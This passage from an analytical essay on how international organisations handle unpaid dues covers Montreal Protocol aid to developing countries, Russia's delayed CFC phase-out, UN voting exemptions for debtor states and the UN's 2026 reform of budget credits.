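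If the donor allows the fund to cash only 5 a year, others bear the burden, because the fund must postpone projects or pay for them with other donors' money. The fund also takes a risk when it approves projects based on a note, because the donor's parliament might later refuse to provide the cash. A note is still a firmer promise than a pledge made in a speech, since the donor has signed for a definite sum.

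Promissory notes suit funds that approve large grants and pay them out slowly. They are much less useful to an inspectorate that spends most of its dues on salaries within the year. Because donors use notes for convenience, the fund cannot tell from a note whether a donor is short of money.

### When the organisation has no cash to lend

Every deferral is in effect a loan from the organisation to the member. The UN can easily afford to lend to its small debtors. In early 2025, Guterres listed ten members whose arrears had reached the two-year limit. Excluding Venezuela, the other nine needed to pay a total of about $5.5 million to get back below it, less than 0.2 per cent of one year's regular budget.

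The UN could not afford a similar loan to its largest member, and the United States has shown little sign of wanting one. On the UN's usual terms, the United States would have to pay its current dues plus a sixth of its debt, or roughly $2.8 billion a year. That is nearly three times what it had paid in 2026 by the end of September. Spreading out old debts does not help much when a government is not paying its current dues in full.

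An organisation may be unable to grant a large member's request to defer its dues, even if the request is sincere. If an organisation spends 100 a year and a member that owes 22 asks to pay a year late, the organisation needs 22 in reserve. If it has only 10, it must cut 12 from its work or pay its staff and suppliers late. Interest at 6 per cent would bring in 1.32, but a year too late to help pay current salaries. The organisation could avoid this by limiting the total it defers at any one time to what its reserves can cover. With reserves of 10, it could let 100 members with dues of 0.1 each pay a year late, but it would have to refuse the member that owed 22.

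## Aid that pays for poorer members' participation

Payment plans don't help members that will never have the money. Many of these members also face incremental costs, such as refitting factories to meet a treaty's rules, that far exceed their dues. Richer members can pay these costs for them. The aid then also tests a government's willingness to comply, because a government that has received the full cost of complying can no longer blame a lack of money if it fails to do so.

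Suppose that complying costs each of two states 2.5 and is worth only 1 to each. One state cannot raise 2.5, and the other could but would rather not. Without aid, neither complies. If each receives 2.5, both comply, and nobody learns which of them had been unable to. Only a failure to comply after the aid arrives helps other members tell unwillingness from inability, and even then they must check that the grant was large enough and that the country had people who could spend it. Giving aid first should suit both Chayes and Chayes and their critics, Downs and colleagues, because states get help before they face penalties, and the case for penalties is clearer if they still don't comply.

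Since a 1990 amendment, the Montreal Protocol has stated that developing countries' capacity to comply depends on richer members' aid. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can give notice that inadequate aid has left it unable to comply. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do.

### Who pays and who receives

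The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of giving up the chemicals that the treaty controls. These were first CFCs and similar gases, then HCFCs, which replaced CFCs and do less harm to the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners that do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

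A developing country qualifies for aid from the fund if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main CFCs and halons (gases for putting out fires) when it joined the treaty or at any time before 1999. Nearly 150 of the 198 parties qualify, and they also get later deadlines for phasing out these gases. The rule doesn't depend on income per head, so Kuwait and Bahrain qualify. China also qualifies and owes the fund nothing, although it pays a large share of the UN budget.

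The other parties, about 50 mostly richer states, contribute according to the UN scale, adjusted so that their shares add up to the whole and none exceeds 22 per cent. The Multilateral Fund (2025) reported that it had taken in $5.06 billion by May 2025, including interest and promissory notes. Its treasurer's reports have generally shown that donors paid more than 90 per cent of what they had agreed to pay, and that Russia and other former Soviet states owed much of the rest.

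That is a good record for a fund that cannot punish non-payment by taking away a member's vote. Contributions are small, which must help. Donors also benefit because their companies sell many of the substitute chemicals and much of the new equipment, which is the private benefit in Sandler's joint product model.

### Working out the extra cost

Suppose a refrigerator factory has to replace machinery that uses HFCs.

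| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| New equipment | 3.0 |
| Less: replacement that was due anyway | −1.0 |
| Plus: extra running costs | 0.5 |
| Grant | 2.5 |

The fund deducts the 1.0 million because the factory would have spent it even without the treaty. It adds the 0.5 million because the new refrigerant or its parts cost more, but it pays these extra costs only for a limited period.

The deduction is the hardest figure to check. The fund's staff can check the price of the new equipment with its supplier, but only the owner knows when the old machines would have needed replacing. If the owner claims that they would have lasted another 20 years, and the staff believe it, the grant rises to 3.5 million, which is 40 per cent too much, even if every invoice is accurate.

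The fund limits the damage with price caps. Its guidelines for HFCs allow at most $13.76 per kilogram that a domestic refrigerator factory phases out. If this factory used 150 tonnes a year, the cap would be about $2.06 million, and the owner would have to find the other $440,000 or convert more cheaply. At 200 tonnes, the cap would be $2.75 million, enough to cover the whole grant. The cap per kilogram is 32 per cent higher for small firms that make commercial refrigerators or air conditioners, unless a multinational corporation owns part of them.

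A cap protects donors from inflated claims but weakens the test. If a factory's actual compliance costs exceed the cap, it can still truthfully say that it lacked the money.

Factories could install HFC equipment just to collect a grant for removing it. To prevent this, the Multilateral Fund sets cut-off dates and does not normally pay to convert capacity that firms added after 1 January 2020, or 2024 for countries on the later timetable. The carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had created a similar incentive. Factories making a particular refrigerant could sell credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product and a very strong greenhouse gas. The credits were worth many times the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it in order to destroy it. The Multilateral Fund instead pays the cost of reducing HFC-23 emissions, so factories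 have much less to gain from producing extra gas.

The fund has largely stopped measuring costs for the smallest users and pays them flat rates based on how much they use. A country that used up to 15 tonnes of HFCs a year to service equipment can get $135,000 for the first stage of cuts, and one that used between 300 and 360 tonnes can get $360,000. Flat rates will overpay some countries and underpay others, but a detailed study of each country's costs could easily use up much of such a small grant.

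### Money in instalments

A government that wants money to phase down HFCs submits a plan to the fund's Executive Committee and signs an agreement lasting several years. It must commit to meeting at least the first target, a 10 per cent cut, without asking for more money. By signing, it gives up most of its right to claim later that it cannot afford to comply.

The committee releases the grant in instalments, called tranches. With each request, the government must report how it used the previous tranche and submit a work plan for the next. Larger users must also submit independently verified figures for the chemicals they consume. The committee checks a selection of small users each year and pays up to $30,000 per check. If a country misses its target, the committee can withhold the next tranche and reduce the grant by a set amount for every kilogram over the limit.

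The committee also takes money back. In Jordan, the fund had paid to convert an air-conditioning factory from HFCs to propane. The committee invited a proposal to use the equipment for another product at no extra cost. Later, in May 2025, it told the UN agency running the project to return the remaining balance by the end of July.

Paying in instalments can't guarantee that a country keeps complying after the last payment. The fund paid China's CFC producers to close, and production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of these gases, were rising, and others later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. China acknowledged some illegal production and stepped up inspections, and emissions soon fell again. Because donors had already paid for the closures, the other parties could treat new production as a failure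 of enforcement rather than a lack of means, which is roughly how such aid should work.

It worked because monitoring stations happened to be close enough to locate the source. The atmosphere still contains more HFC-23 than countries' reported emissions can explain, and nobody has accounted for the gap.

### A smaller fund for 2027–2029

The parties set the size of the fund every three years, after their technical panel estimates how much developing countries need. For 2027–2029 the panel estimated between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the previous figure was a record $965 million.

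Only $360 million of the new total will come from new contributions. The other $335 million is carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings. At the maximum share of 22 per cent of the new contributions, the United States would pay about $26 million a year, a small fraction of its UN dues.

The Ozone Secretariat calls the settlement adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The settlement covers 41 to 57 per cent of the panel's estimate.

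Donors can cite slow past spending as a reason to pay less. In May 2025 the fund had $594 million unallocated, and the committee had approved only $153 million for projects at its two meetings over the previous year. Approvals have since sped up, with $111 million approved for 93 countries and two wider programmes at a single meeting in mid-2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Two meetings of that size each year would use about $668 million in three years. The settlement therefore covers roughly the present pace and leaves almost nothing for the growth that the panel expected.

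Most developing countries must make their 10 per cent cut by 2029. If the aid programme is underfunded and some of them fail because grants are late or missing, the treaty allows them to blame the donors, an excuse the programme was meant to remove.

### Russia misses the deadline

The Multilateral Fund could not help Russia because the treaty classed it as a developed country. Russia therefore owed contributions and had to stop producing and using CFCs by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the deadline and asked for more time. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined Russia in a statement about similar difficulties. Their economies had shrunk badly after the collapse of communism, and Russia still had a large CFC industry.

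The treaty's Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that examines failures to comply, treated these statements as admissions that the countries expected to break the rules, rather than as requests to change the deadline. This allowed it to question the countries and recommend conditions. It asked Russia for a detailed phase-out plan with political backing, and for figures on what it produced, used and exported.

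In December 1995 the parties supported international aid for Russia but attached conditions. Russia had to keep supplying information and could export the chemicals only to developing countries and some former Soviet states, which were not to resell them. A profitable black market for CFCs already existed in countries that had banned new production. Russia objected to the export limits, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway.

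The aid came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, which committed about $60 million to help Russian companies convert. The World Bank managed the project and paid the money in stages, while the Implementation Committee reviewed Russia's data and progress. Later the facility and a group of donor governments paid the remaining producers to close. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late. Belarus and Ukraine received similar aid on similar conditions and also phased out the chemicals.

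Enforcement had limited success, since Russia got most of the delay it wanted. But during those years it reported to a committee that could hold up its funding, and the factories did close. The other parties had few alternatives. A trade ban would have hurt Russian companies that were trying to convert and might have driven more of the chemicals onto the black market.

It is less clear whether Russia had been unable to comply. In 1995, many companies that used CFCs could not have afforded the new equipment they needed. Closing a chemical plant takes much less money, though it eliminates jobs and profits. Paying the producers probably made them willing to comply at least as much as it made them able to.

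### Nuclear aid and what it costs the recipient

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Technical Cooperation Fund pays for equipment, training and expert advice in areas such as cancer treatment, farming and water supply. This aid can make a poorer member more willing to stay and pay its dues. It mostly does not cover the cost of complying with nuclear inspections, so it cannot be used to test whether a member is able to comply.

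Contributions to the fund are voluntary. Members agree on an annual target, which was a little under €100 million in the mid-2020s, and each has a suggested share that follows the agency's scale of assessments. The invented country of 20 million people has a share of about 0.028 per cent, so its suggested contribution would be less than €30,000 a year.

Recipients also pay 5 per cent of the cost of their national programmes, and the agency signs no contracts until it has received at least half of this charge. For a €1 million programme, a country would owe €50,000 and have to pay €25,000 before work began. When allocating money, the agency also considers whether a member has paid its share of the target. These rules give a poor country a direct reason to pay something, and a small payment is some evidence that it values the project. But a ministry with no foreign currency can lose a radiotherapy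 machine because it cannot pay €25,000.

If contributions fall short of the target, the agency has to delay or shrink projects. It also approves some projects it has no money for, which stay on a list until a donor chooses to pay for them. Donors prefer certain kinds of project and certain countries, so a sound proposal that interests none of them may never start. The Group of 77 has long asked for project funding to be as assured and predictable as the budget for inspections.

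### Paying for another state's disarmament

The United States had a far stronger interest in the result when it began paying to dismantle Soviet weapons. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million on what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Over the next two decades the programme paid to destroy missiles, submarines and bombers and to guard nuclear material. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia in return for aid and security assurances. Ukraine also received reactor fuel in exchange.

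The law required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to investing substantially of its own resources in dismantlement, not reusing parts in new weapons, and letting Americans verify the work. Much of the money went to American contractors, which made the aid easier to defend in Congress and harder for officials abroad to steal.

A strong interest in the outcome makes a donor reliable but weakens its bargaining position. Suppose that destroying a group of missiles costs 5 and is worth 10 to the donor and 2 to the state that owns them. The owner will not pay for this alone, because the cost exceeds its benefit. The donor gains 5 even if it pays the whole bill, so its threat to withdraw unless the owner contributes is not very believable. Big Atlantis had the same difficulty with Little Atlantis.

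Paying for a poorer member's participation can lead to waste. The United States spent about $95 million on a Russian plant for disposing of liquid rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. Russia had no money at stake in the plant and little reason to mention its plans. Afterwards, American officials sought firmer commitments before building anything.

Aid of this kind also lasts only as long as the recipient accepts it. Russia ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States at the end of 2014. By then, relations had collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea, and Russia could afford to guard its own nuclear material. The United States still had an interest in keeping that material safe but could no longer pay for its protection.

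### Payment for cuts that would have happened anyway

By mid-2025, projects supported by the Multilateral Fund had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals, weighted by the damage each does, compared with the 488,766 tonnes the fund had expected. The total covers everything factories stopped making or using, and nobody knows how much of this they would have given up without a grant. Some exporters would have switched anyway, because their customers in richer countries no longer bought goods containing CFCs.

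The first years of HFC cuts give more reason for doubt. Almost all parties have met their initial targets, and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But by mid-2025 completed projects had removed only 895 of the 12,180 tonnes of HFCs covered by approved projects, so factory conversions cannot explain much of the early success. The initial targets were also generous, because the formula for most developing countries adds an allowance for HCFCs to the HFCs they used in 2020–2022.

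The fund's spending may still have helped, because it also pays for import licences, customs training and the officials who write the rules, all of which can reduce consumption without converting any factories. The later cuts, which reach 80 per cent or more, will also be much harder to make without new equipment. But the fund is not responsible for every target that a recipient meets. A stricter fund would pay less for the easy early steps and keep more for the later ones, but some governments might then never start.

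### Who controls the money

Aid can give donors power over a regime that members are supposed to run together. The Multilateral Fund limits this by dividing the 14 seats on its Executive Committee equally between donors and recipients. The committee normally works by consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither group can impose conditions or approve grants without the support of most of the other's members.

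Donors still decide how much to contribute, which is the larger power. Developing countries held seven seats on the committee but did not get the sum the panel said they needed. Even so, they had far more say over their aid than Russia had over its own in the 1990s, or than a country has while it waits for a donor to pick its project from the nuclear agency's list.

The World Bank, three UN agencies and some donor governments run the Multilateral Fund's projects and earn fees on those approved, so they also have little reason to challenge a generous estimate of a project's cost. Their support costs account for $450 million of the $4.28 billion that the fund has approved since 1991, or 10.5 per cent. The fund's secretariat reviews proposals before the committee sees them, which is probably the fund's most useful protection against inflated claims.

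### When aid does not end

The fund has paid some factories to convert more than once. A firm that used a grant to replace CFCs with HFCs complied with the treaty at the time, and it can now get another grant to replace the HFCs. Refusing the second grant would punish the firm for complying early. But firms may learn to wait for the next grant before converting, and donors cannot be sure that any conversion will be the last. The panel expects the funding needed to fall to $600–700 million for 2033–2035, more than 40 years after the fund began.

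Government staff are a more lasting expense. The fund still renews the grants that support many countries' national ozone offices. If these grants stopped, some governments would take over the salaries, but others would let the offices close, and the regime would lose the people there who collect its data. The same could happen to an AI testing office that a poor country had set up with foreign aid. A regime could reduce its share of the salaries a little each year, but only where the government's revenue is growing. In the poorest countries, it may be cheaper to subsidize the offices permanently than to keep rebuilding them after they close.

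Loans can cover some costs instead of grants. Efficient cooling equipment pays for itself by saving electricity, so the fund has set aside $40 million for two projects that will lend money to buyers and return it to the fund after eight years. In July 2026 the fund reported that the committee had decided to go ahead. Loans are no use for funding inspectors or customs officers, because their work brings in no money for repayment.

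## Waivers decided case by case

Aid from a treaty fund pays for machinery or training, but seldom for a member's dues. A member that can afford neither its dues nor the instalments of a payment plan can still ask the other members for a waiver. Most waivers lift a penalty but leave the debt in place, although people who hear of an "exemption" can easily assume that the country no longer has to pay.

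### What happens to the debt

Suppose a member whose dues are 1 a year already owes 6 and pays nothing for another year. Its position at the end of that year depends on what the other members decided at its start.

| Decision | Total debt | Part overdue | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the penalty | 7 | 7 | Yes, until the waiver expires |
| Postpone the old debt | 7 | 1 | Only if postponed debt does not count towards the limit |
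| Cancel the old debt | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Under Article 19, a UN member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues. An exemption only lifts this penalty. The General Assembly resolution that let Bolivia and São Tomé vote in October 2025 reaffirmed that members must bear their share of the expenses. It did not cancel any debt or set a later date for payment.

Cancelling a debt of 6 means that the other members pay more or the organisation does less. Lifting a penalty costs them nothing at first, but it costs them later if the member no longer has a reason to pay. São Tomé's debt to the UN grew by half between 2001 and 2019, and the Assembly exempted it several times in those years.

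### From request to expiry

Bolivia lost its vote in the General Assembly on 1 January 2025. To get it back without paying, it had to send a request to the Assembly's president at least two weeks before the Committee on Contributions met in June. The Assembly set this deadline in 1999, in resolution 54/237 C, to give the Committee time to review each case. According to the United Nations, the deadline for the 2026 session was 15 May.

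The Assembly urges applicants to provide as much supporting information as possible. In 2025 it also asked them to consider sending their evidence before the deadline, to leave time to collect further details.

The Committee can only advise. In June 2025 it recommended exemptions for Bolivia and São Tomé. The Assembly's budget committee took up the question on 6 October and approved both exemptions the next day without a vote. Members had already agreed on the draft in informal consultations led by Guinea's delegate. The full Assembly adopted the decision on 14 October, also without a vote. The exemptions lasted until the Assembly's session ended in September 2026, after which each country needed a new exemption or had to pay enough to bring its arrears below the limit.

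This procedure is slow for the states it is meant to help. Bolivia went nine and a half months without a vote and then had one for about eleven months. São Tomé's exemption expired when the previous session ended in early September, so it could not vote for about five weeks while it waited for the renewal. A regime could avoid most of this delay by letting its expert committee grant a provisional waiver until the members decide.

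### Four debtors in 2025

Four states were over the limit when the Assembly's session opened in September 2025. The table shows the minimum payment that would have restored each state's vote, which is less than its total debt. The later figures are from Guterres (2025), *Lettre datée du 3 septembre 2025, adressée au Président de l'Assemblée générale*.

| Member | Early 2025 | 3 September 2025 | Result in October |
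|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | $449,775 | $448,288 | No vote |
| Bolivia | $772,364 | $762,957 | Exemption |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $785,900 | $785,653 | Exemption |
| Venezuela | $115,702,476 | $115,615,828 | No vote |

Bolivia had some evidence that it was unable to pay rather than unwilling. It had exceeded the limit before and paid enough to get back under it in February 2019, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 February 2019 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2019). By 2024 its government was so short of dollars that it struggled to import fuel.

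MercoPress (2025) reported that Diego Pary, a former foreign minister, instead blamed President Luis Arce for poor management and a lack of commitment to multilateral diplomacy. Pary was hardly neutral, because he had served under Evo Morales, who had since become Arce's rival. Even if he was right about the management, the Assembly could still have been right to grant the exemption. Bad policy contributes to most debt crises, so if it disqualified members, almost no government could get relief except after a natural disaster. But if bad policy never disqualified a member, a government could qualify for an exemption by overspending.

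The Assembly did not settle this question. It referred to the Committee's report instead of giving reasons of its own.

São Tomé's difficulty dates back to at least 2006, when it asked for an exemption and submitted information through its acting head of mission in New York. According to the United Nations, the Assembly agreed and invited the government to send information to the Committee on Contributions if similar circumstances arose again.

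They did arise again, but by 2025 the main obstacle was probably the old debt. To get its vote back, São Tomé would have needed to pay more than 20 times its annual dues of about $37,000. It might have been able to pay its current dues in full and still have needed an exemption, so the Committee could not learn very much from evidence about the country's present finances, which is what an annual review mostly examines.

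### Afghanistan and Venezuela

Afghanistan could have regained its vote with a smaller payment than either exempted state would have needed to make. Its delegate told the Assembly that being refused an exemption for a second consecutive year was "deeply concerning and disheartening", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries*. He said his country's hardships stemmed "largely from the Taliban's failure and unwillingness to address the ongoing crisis".

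The Taliban have ruled Afghanistan since 2021, but the Assembly has not accepted their delegates, and diplomats of the former republic still occupy the seat. These diplomats want the vote but have no tax revenue. The Taliban collect well over $2 billion a year and could probably pay $448,288, but they have little reason to fund their opponents' vote. Taking the vote away therefore does not put useful pressure on anyone.

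Afghanistan's failure to pay was beyond its control if the member is the delegation, which could not pay, but not if the member is the state, because the people who control the state's treasury chose to spend the money on something else. The second reading is closer to how international law treats debts, since a state keeps its debts when its government changes, and this makes refusing the waiver defensible. That reading also means a delegation can lose its vote because of decisions by a government it opposes.

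Venezuela's minimum payment was about 150 times Bolivia's, and leniency is harder to justify for a debt of that size. But size cannot be the only test, because Afghanistan owed the least of the four and did not have the easiest case.

### How often members need a waiver

Most members that lose their votes get them back by paying. Of the ten states that Guterres listed in early 2025, four were still over the limit by June, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 June 2025 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2025). The six that had paid included Ecuador, which had to pay $3.33 million, more than four times as much as Bolivia. In February 2026 the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had also paid enough, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

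Exemptions have gone to a small group of states, several of them more than once. The Assembly exempted Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Somalia in 2016. In 2021 it exempted the same states except Guinea-Bissau, according to The Weekend Leader's *UNGA allows 3 states in serious arrears to vote* (2021). São Tomé received exemptions in at least five years between 2006 and 2025.

Even so, three of the four states exempted in 2016 later paid enough to get below the limit.

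- Comoros needed to pay $873,437 in 2016 and almost exactly the same in January 2021. By early 2022 the figure had fallen to $412,821, and Comoros was no longer on the list at the start of 2025.
- Guinea-Bissau needed $409,118 in 2016 and was off the list by January 2021. It went over the limit again in early 2025, this time by only $28,980, and paid within months.
- Somalia needed $1.44 million in January 2021 and paid off its arrears in 2024.

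Repeated exemptions evidently do not stop a state from eventually paying, but payment can take a long time. Comoros was over the limit in 2015 and still over it in 2022. There is no way to tell whether these states would have paid sooner without an exemption.

### A formula for waivers

Members can also grant waivers by formula, so nobody has to judge whether a member's plea is true. In 2001 the Council of Ministers of the Organisation of African Unity decided to consider a temporary exemption from sanctions for any member that paid 30 per cent of its arrears. It exempted six states that had paid that much and kept the sanctions on six others, including São Tomé.

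By 2004, when the African Union had replaced the Organization of African Unity, the Central African Republic and Guinea-Bissau were back under sanctions, according to the *Decision on the Report of the Sub-Committee on Contributions* on AfricanLII, a database of African law. But Sierra Leone kept its exemption because it was following its rescheduling plan.

The 30 per cent rule is predictable. A finance minister knows exactly what the vote will cost, and the other members cannot favour a friend without breaking their own rule. The rule also brings in money, whereas an exemption granted by judgement may not. If the member that owes 6 used the rule every year, it would pay 1.8 in the first year and 1.56 in the second, after another year's dues of 1 had been added to its debt. Its payments would gradually fall towards 1 a year, the same as any other member pays. Its debt just before each payment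 would fall towards 3.33 but never be cleared.

The formula's weakness is that it counts how much a member has paid but does not account for how poor it is. A rich government that has been withholding its dues can easily pay 30 per cent, while a state with no money stays under sanctions. If the UN had applied the rule to São Tomé's debt at the end of 2019, the country would have had to pay about $272,000, more than five times what it paid in its better years. The UN's method suits such a country better but has collected very little from São Tomé.

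A fixed rule is even less suitable when a member cannot transfer its payment. The North Atlantic Salmon Conservation Organization (NASCO), a fisheries body based in Edinburgh, has had difficulty receiving Russia's contributions there. NASCO's *Report of the April Inter Sessional Meeting* (2026) records that its finance committee discussed the problem and that the chair then reminded members that a party loses its right to take part in decisions after two years of non-payment. If nobody finds a way to move the money, applying that rule mechanically would punish Russia whether or not it was willing to pay. A new payment route would be a better remedy, and another fisheries body in the United Kingdom has already found one.

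### Precedent and favouritism

Deciding each case separately lets members take account of a dollar shortage or a blocked bank transfer, but later applicants can cite each decision as a precedent. Large debtors can do this too. After the Soviet Union avoided the Article 19 penalty in 1965, the United States reserved the right to cite that precedent. Stating the reasons for each waiver limits this risk, because a waiver granted to a state with no foreign currency is a poor precedent for a state that issues dollars.

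Giving reasons for a decision also protects the members that make it. When delegates settle a draft in informal consultations and adopt it without a vote, a government that is refused a waiver can easily suspect that the decision was political, even if it was not.

A regime could use a formula for its smallest members and judgement for the rest. For example, any member at the minimum rate could keep its vote as long as it paid the current year's dues, whatever it owed from earlier years. São Tomé would then have to pay roughly $37,000 a year, which is less than it has paid in some years, and its debt would stop growing. The experts would have more time for cases like Bolivia's and Venezuela's, where the sums are larger and the causes are in dispute.

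### What a request should contain

Two letters from Bolivia show the kind of evidence governments offer. In 1987 Bolivia asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) not to take away its vote. According to the IAEA, Bolivia said that falling tin and natural gas prices had forced it to shut most of its state mines, and that income per head had fallen by 40 per cent in four years. Other members could check the price claim because commodity prices are public.

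Bolivia also said that it had met most of its obligations to other UN organisations. That is evidence of good faith, but it raises the question of why Bolivia put this agency last.

By 1990 Bolivia was blaming its arrears on an economic crisis that had lasted more than half a decade. The IAEA recorded that this time Bolivia offered $31,389 of the $41,410 it needed to pay to keep its vote. Paying three-quarters of the minimum is more convincing evidence that it couldn't pay in full than a longer account of its economic problems, because a government that didn't care about the agency would have kept the money.

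A sound request would combine the strengths of both letters. It would say what event stopped the payments and when, give the country's foreign currency reserves, and list the creditors the government had paid since then. If a bank had refused a transfer, the request would include the refusal. It would also offer whatever the member could pay now and estimate when normal payments could resume. A very poor state may need help to assemble all this, and the committee should ask for much less when the debt is $20,000.

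### When a waiver should end

UN exemptions expire at the end of a session, so a member that still needs one has to apply again, and the other members don't have to vote to withdraw it. However, Bolivia and São Tomé could keep their votes until September 2026 without making any payment, and the Assembly's resolution did not provide for an earlier end if their finances improved.

A regime that wanted more than this could make a waiver lapse when the member misses a promised payment. The African Union's practice is close to this. It kept Sierra Leone's exemption in place while the country followed its plan. In 2013 its Executive Council recommended ending the Democratic Republic of Congo's temporary exemption because the country had honoured its commitments, according to AfricanLII (2013). Ending a waiver as soon as the member's economy recovers would require someone to monitor the economy,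 and would gain little if the waiver lasts only one year, though it seems fairer.

Renewals are harder to limit. If regimes had allowed no more than three renewals, São Tomé would have lost its vote long ago and probably paid nothing more. A regime could instead ask for a little more at each renewal, such as a token payment at the first and a full year's dues at the second.

After a decade or more of renewals, members might also consider cancelling part of the old debt. São Tomé's minimum payment is about 0.02 per cent of one year of the UN's regular budget, so the money hardly matters. But Georgia, Niger and Somalia paid off their arrears in full, and they could fairly object if part of another state's debt were cancelled. Members could partly answer that objection by cancelling a dollar of old debt for every dollar the debtor paid beyond its current dues, and by offering the same terms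 to every member that had been in arrears for as long.

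## Keeping the work funded when contributions do not arrive

A member with a deferral or a waiver pays less this year, but the organisation's salaries, rents and suppliers' bills stay the same. Someone else therefore bears the cost, and in practice much of it falls on whoever is least able to refuse it. The organisation can draw on its reserves, cut its work, pay suppliers late or charge its other members more.

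### Where the UN found the money

The UN collected 76.7 per cent of its regular-budget assessments for 2025, the lowest rate in seven years, according to UN Press' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). The UN cannot borrow as a government can, but it had two reserves for such gaps, the Working Capital Fund and the Special Account. Members advance the money for the Working Capital Fund, which is meant to hold $250 million, less than a month of regular-budget spending. In May, the UN's head of management said it had used up both reserves and begun 2026 with no spare cash, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch* (2026).

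The remaining option was to cut spending. The UN is legally bound to pay salaries, leases and signed contracts, so it mostly cut work for which it had not yet hired or contracted anyone. ISHR's *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis* reports that independent human rights experts halved their country visits, the committees that monitor human rights treaties cut their sessions by nearly a third, and a recruitment freeze kept an inquiry into atrocities in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo from operating fully. ISHR campaigns for this work, so it naturally stresses these losses, but they fit the general pattern of the UN cutting the work that was easiest to stop, which may not have been the least useful.

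The UN cut peacekeeping spending by 15 per cent and also delayed paying governments for the equipment they had sent. The United Nations reported that in May 2026 it was paying for troops on time in all active missions but was nine months behind on payments for equipment. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, waiting for the unpaid $483 million would cost these governments about $29 million a year. A government could take its vehicles home, but that would weaken a mission it had agreed to support.

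The General Assembly also lets the UN pool cash among active peacekeeping missions, so one mission can use money that members paid for another. Pooling brings in no new money, but it probably makes it harder for a government to fund only the missions it likes, at least while the loans between missions last.

At the end of April 2026, the UN had enough cash to meet its regular-budget obligations until mid-August. It was still short in July, and the large payments from China and the United States did not arrive until September.

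### Credits for money that never arrived

The UN's own rules made these shortages worse. When it spent less than its approved budget, it had to return the difference to members as credits against later bills. That was reasonable if the UN had collected the whole budget, but the rule applied no matter how much cash had come in.

Suppose the budget is 100 and a member with a 20 per cent share pays nothing. The UN collects and spends 80. Its accounts show 20 unspent, so it owes members 20 in credits, although it has no money left. The members that paid receive 16 of these credits, and the one that did not receives 4. The table shows what happens if the budget stays at 100, the same member never pays and each year's credits reduce the next year's bills.

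| Year | Billed after credits | Collected and spent | Credits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 51.2 | 48.8 |

By the third year, a member that does not pay its fifth of the budget has shrunk the work by almost half. The other members' combined payments have also fallen, from 80 to 51.2, because they receive credits for savings that the UN never made.

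The actual decline was slower, because credits took longer to reach members' bills and some debtors eventually paid. But PassBlue reported that credits in 2026 equalled 9.3 per cent of the regular budget and would rise to about 13 per cent in 2027. The United States, which is charged the largest share of the budget, received the largest credits. NATO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, return only surpluses held in cash.

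### The four-year change

Secretary-General António Guterres had already proposed suspending credits whenever a cash shortage threatened the next year's budget. Members could not agree and postponed the question, according to UN News' *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy' as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025). On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly adopted a new method by consensus for a four-year trial. The Group of 77 had wanted three years and the United States five.

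Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN still returns to members money from cancelled commitments, income above its forecast, and dues that it received but did not spend. It records the rest, which results from non-payment, in separate accounts. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, explained in PassBlue's *'We've Prevented a Crash,' Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (2026) that the UN will owe members this money but pay it only when the missing dues arrive.

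In the example, the bills now stay at 100 and the UN can keep spending 80 a year. If the debtor later pays its old 20 and every member pays its current bill, the UN receives 120 against assessments of 100 and returns the extra 20. If the debtor pays the old 20 but not its current bill, the UN receives 100 and returns nothing.

The change should let the UN keep more than $1.2 billion. Under the old rule, it would have had to return $225 million in July 2026, $420 million in January 2027 and $900 million in July 2027, or about $1.5 billion in total, according to figures in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Ramanathan now expects to return around $320 million over the 12 months, UN Press' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026) reported. The difference comes from members that pay, because their bills will be higher than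 they would have been with the credits.

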